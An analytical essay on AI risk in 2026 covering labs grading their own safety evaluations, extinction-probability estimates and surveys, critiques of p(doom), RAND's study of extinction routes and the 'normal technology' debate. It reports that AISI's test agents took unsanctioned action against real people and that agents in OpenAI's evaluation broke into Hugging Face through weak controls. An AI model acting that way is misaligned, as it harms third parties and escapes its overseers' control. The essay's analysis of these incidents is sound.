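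AISI itself had a similar problem during a routine cyber evaluation, when its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed and investigated the incident. Measuring a dangerous ability can therefore create some of the danger, particularly when the test is connected to the outside world.

### Companies marking their own work

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, chose the tests, ran most of them and interpreted the results. Its leadership also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic has the same control over its own thresholds. Each company loses money if it holds a model back, so each has an interest in finding that a model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient.

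The companies can also change the definitions. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The old text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific and so easier to test, but it also seems to set a higher bar, and outsiders cannot show that the company would have reached the same conclusions under the old wording.

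Self-assessment has advantages. A company knows its model best, can test versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, and can keep details of possible attacks private. OpenAI's handling of Astra is also evidence against the simplest accusation, that companies will always find their models safe. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, gave the model the most serious rating and published unfavourable outside findings.

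Still, the outside testers worked within limits set by the company. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI couldn't complete all the tests it wanted. If a company says its model can break into a browser, an outsider can check by watching it happen once. It takes far longer to check that a model can't help build a new weapon or won't attack a third party, and these are the claims a company most wants others to accept.

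## The extinction warnings of 2026 and the probabilities attached to them

In 2026 some of the most alarming public warnings came from people who work for the companies that build frontier models or the organisations that test them. Several gave a p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These warnings sound more precise than those Hawking and Musk gave in 2014, which included no probabilities, but a stated probability can still be a guess.

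### From a letter to a resignation

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 people signed without giving their names. A day later, the statement had more than 1,200 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

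The request was milder than the pause letter of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could still sign it. The signatories also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

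The tone changed on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

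Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, while Coxon's decade ends around 2030. The Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's period correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which cuts it by more than half.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* reports that one of his worries was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could turn much of the internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Altman agreed with the call, but Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the call inadequate because a company that believes the danger is real can stop without waiting for its rivals.

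Irving was one of twelve current and former AI company employees whose video interviews the non-profit Palisade Research released that autumn. He compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said they were at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but they don't measure how common those views are.

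The most specific warning came at Thanksgiving from Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR. In an article addressed to his loved ones, he put the risk to humanity by 2030 at 50%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). He also advised his family to store some cash and two weeks of food and water, according to Kumar's *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027!* (2026). Jurkovic probably knows more than most people about what current models can do. But METR's tests don't produce a probability of extinction, so he used his own judgement to get from a time horizon to 50%.

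### What the figures refer to

The people quoted in the news were not all estimating the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay, points out that several of the September estimates rest on different assumptions. With Jurkovic's and Nanda's added, they compare as follows:

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
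| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not reported | None |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nikola Jurkovic, METR | 50% | Extinction or loss of control to machines | To the end of 2030 | No slowdown |

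Williams could give a much lower figure without changing his views. If he thought there was a 50% chance of a slowdown, and that a slowdown would remove the danger for those three years, his overall estimate would be 35%. It is unclear whether Irving's figure covers the next five years or the next five hundred.

Published estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual figures from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, for LeCun, and warns that people define "doom" differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control.

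Hinton told CNN in August that he put the risk at 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted by Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*). LeCun agrees that these numbers are guesses, but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He is more worried that a few companies will control AI and with it most of the information people see, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

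### What the surveys found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put the same question to 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events in the near future, and the rest were experts on particular risks or on extinction in general. The participants read one another's arguments over several months and could revise their answers. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Most of that gap remained after the discussion. The figures are also old, since the tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

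The largest regular survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes its main question on extinction, which is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question sets no time limit. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. Among the 1,321 who answered this question, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

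AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. It had emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

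The median doubled between the two rounds, but this exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them raise their estimates.

Answers to this survey also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round, a separate group of researchers was asked about a catastrophe caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice that of the group asked the general question, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. The 2024 respondents also thought machines would probably be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that automating every occupation would not become feasible until 2098. Different definitions may explain part of that 56-year gap,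 but it still shows that the survey is imprecise.

People who cite the result often mention only extinction, although the question also covered futures in which humanity survives but is permanently powerless. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

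Several smaller polls followed the September warnings, and their results depend even more on who took part:

- The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. All had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.
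- The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%. Others considered the risk low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.
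- An earlier survey of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk found a median of about 50% before the speakers had begun. People who choose to spend an evening on extinction are more worried than most.

The Cybernews result can't be compared with the AI Impacts one because "very plausible" isn't a probability. Its sample of 103 also wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

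*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, surveyed 272 experts on AI risk and covered harms less severe than extinction. Of these experts, 269 had at least two years' experience in the field, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. In a chart that Scribner reproduces, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if companies carry on as they are. This figure can be higher than most estimates of extinction without contradicting them, because a catastrophe can leave nearly everybody alive.

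Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answer matched the researchers' latest median, but Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys.

In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely, though "somewhat likely" could mean 60% to one person and 5% to another. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The two results are compatible, since a useful product can be dangerous.

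### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give such figures no weight. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026 because p(doom) was more influential than ever. They object that people trust a number more than a vague fear, even when the number is based only on that fear. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty.

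A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no obvious reference class, though forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. The estimate depends on which class they choose, and no data can show which choice is right. Counting new technologies that people once feared would give a probability near zero, while counting species that had to compete with a far more capable one might give a high probability.

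A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do much of this for asteroids, because they understand the physics of orbits and impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, or of how likely people are to lose control of one.

That leaves personal judgement as the basis for these probabilities. Personal judgement is respectable in many fields because we can check whether a forecaster's past judgements were accurate, but a forecaster can't build up a track record on extinction.

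Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a series of similar disasters, and another gives each a 10% chance. When a disaster fails to happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99% and the second 90%. The result favours the first, but only by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. After $n$ such cases, with no disaster in any of them, the evidence favours the first forecaster by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^n = 1.1^n$$

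Ten cases give odds of about 2.6 to 1, and about 30 give odds of 17 to 1, which most people would find fairly convincing. Extinction forecasts can't be compared this way because there is only one planet on which to watch people build superintelligence, and if the disaster happens, nobody will be left to see that the outcome favored the second forecaster.

The same calculation shows that the passage of time alone will provide little evidence about the 2026 warnings. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will favour a forecast of 1% over one of 10%, Hubinger's minimum, by only 1.1 to 1. Jurkovic's 50% is easier to test, because survival to the end of 2030 would favour the 1% forecast by about 2 to 1. After only three years, survival would favour 1% over Williams's 70% by 3.3 to 1. But Jurkovic's and Williams's figures assume that nobody slows AI down. If companies slow down, or pause for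 a few weeks and then resume, people can keep arguing about whether the forecasts still count.

### Do decisions need a number anyway?

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely the danger is. A minister who refuses to restrict AI because the danger is speculative is acting as though the probability were low. Writing the probability down at least lets other people criticise it.

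A simple calculation shows when the number matters. Suppose a restriction costs $C$, a catastrophe would cost $L$, and the restriction would remove a share $r$ of the risk. The restriction is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}$$

If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the restriction, and the restriction would halve the risk, then the break-even probability $p^*$ is 0.2%. The median superforecaster in 2022 (0.38%) and the median AI researcher in 2024 (10%) should then both support the restriction. Their disagreement would matter only for a measure whose break-even point fell between their estimates, so even a very rough probability can sometimes be enough to decide whether to support a measure.

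But a government using this calculation to choose between policies also needs $r$, and p(doom) provides no information about it. If the restriction removed only a thousandth of the risk, because the work moved to another country, it would barely be worth its cost even if a catastrophe were certain. People argue much more about $p$ than about $r$.

The calculation can also justify too much. Homeland Security Newswire's article points out that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when the alternative is extinction. If $L$ is a million times $C$, a one-in-500,000 chance of extinction is enough to justify a measure that halves the risk, and nobody can tell such a chance from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that restricting the release of open models would burden particular people, and that a government owes those people a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition.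 They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them for their own decisions.

This objection is right about any specific figure, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. Most governments prepare for dangers whose probability they can't calculate well, such as a terrorist attack with a new kind of weapon. They usually choose measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Requiring companies to test their models is easier to defend on that basis than banning the models.

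### Forecasts that can be scored

One way to test forecasters before any catastrophe is to score their predictions of events that should come earlier. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered many such questions, including when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on other tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

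This weakens low estimates of extinction risk that rested on the belief that powerful AI was far away, but it is little evidence about whether powerful AI would kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the first few years of results and found no clear relation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and how worried they were about extinction.

Amodei's botnet warning is a better example of a claim about harm, because by September 2027 everyone will know whether AI agents have taken over much of the internet. He only called this possible, so the warning will look prescient if it happens, and he can defend it if it doesn't. Giving a probability would have been riskier for him. It would also have been more useful than a probability of extinction, because we could score it along with dozens of similar forecasts.

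The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts of this kind. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see about a 25% chance that two more of eight large democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This forecast will take 14 years to check, and it can be tested only if progress is in fact rapid.

Even careful forecasters can mislabel a number. According to a commenter discussing *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the institute first presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its report after a critic complained. The two measures differ because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will say "rapid" and therefore think there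 is no chance that most of the panel will.

### Asking how it would happen

Critics of the September warnings mostly asked how AI would cause extinction, rather than for a better estimate of the probability. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She pointed out that nuclear weapons facilities are cut off from the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, needed somebody to carry it in on a USB drive.

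Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that a plague designed on a computer would still have to go through many delicate laboratory steps, where one mistake can ruin the result. He added that designs for chemical weapons have long been available online, and that attacks with them are rare in large part because of controls on materials.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since researchers already ask AI models which experiments to run. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went further, arguing that asking which weapon an AI would use misses the point. He worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and invent something better than nuclear weapons, not one that takes existing ones.

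Xing calls arguments like Soares's "handwaving". The same reasoning works in chess, where a beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without naming the move that will cause it. But the beginner has thousands of earlier games as evidence, and both sides start with equal pieces. We have no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and the machine would start without hands, factories or its own power supply. Soares's argument may still be right, but no number of blocked routes to extinction would count against it, so it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is.

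A team at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to examine the routes to extinction one by one. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

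Nuclear war was judged the least likely route to complete extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive.

The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, but difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive, and a few thousand may be enough for humanity to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to reach everybody and kill more than 99.9999% of them. A combination of diseases might come close to that, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. The third route was to damage the atmosphere by making vast quantities of gases that trap far more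 heat than carbon dioxide does. The team thought this was possible in principle, but it would require an industry that people would have many chances to notice.

The RAND study is useful for showing governments where to put obstacles, for instance in the supply of materials for making viruses, but it is much less useful as reassurance. The team could analyse only weapons that people already understand, and Soares worries about the ones they don't. The study also covered only outcomes in which every human being dies. That would exclude a war that killed seven billion people, and also a future in which machines kept humanity alive but powerless, although the AI Impacts question includes that future.

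The model for this kind of work is a calculation from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the energy such reactions would release with the energy the hot gas would lose. The losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. The first test went ahead three years later.

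Unlike AI researchers, the physicists could write the whole question as a comparison of two quantities, governed by laws that had already passed many tests. Air also can't change its behaviour to defeat the calculation, as an AI system might. Researchers can analyse some links in an AI scenario in a similar way, such as how much material a laboratory needs, but they can't yet do so for whether a future system will deceive the people who oversee it. Neither AI companies nor anyone else can therefore supply a calculation as conclusive as Bethe's. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a reason to stop building or to dismiss the fear.

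### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI models will also take time to have their effect, because companies must turn them into products, people must learn to use them, and regulators will want evidence that they are safe in places like hospitals and power stations. They expect this delay to give society time to notice problems and fix them.

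Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. In their view, a very capable system has only as much power as people give it. Engineers can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other machines they don't completely trust. Perfecting an AI's goals is then only one protection among many. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening computer network defences, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

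Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on jobs and the economy, where it often takes years for AI that scores high on a benchmark to do useful work. It is weaker on loss of control, because an AI can cause harm before it spreads through the economy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's own evaluation, and they became able to attack another company by finding weaknesses in the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the controls were poor and that better ones are possible, and the incident supports that reply too.

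The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in its 2025 essay *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted electricity, often without their employers' permission. The group also thought that AI would speed up AI research itself, even if it spread slowly to hospitals, because that research happens inside a few companies with strong reasons to adopt new tools immediately.

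Later that year, members of the two groups published a joint statement that narrowed the disagreement. They agreed that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, and that such a system would not be normal at all if it came soon. They also agreed that companies should not yet let AI control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive within a few years.
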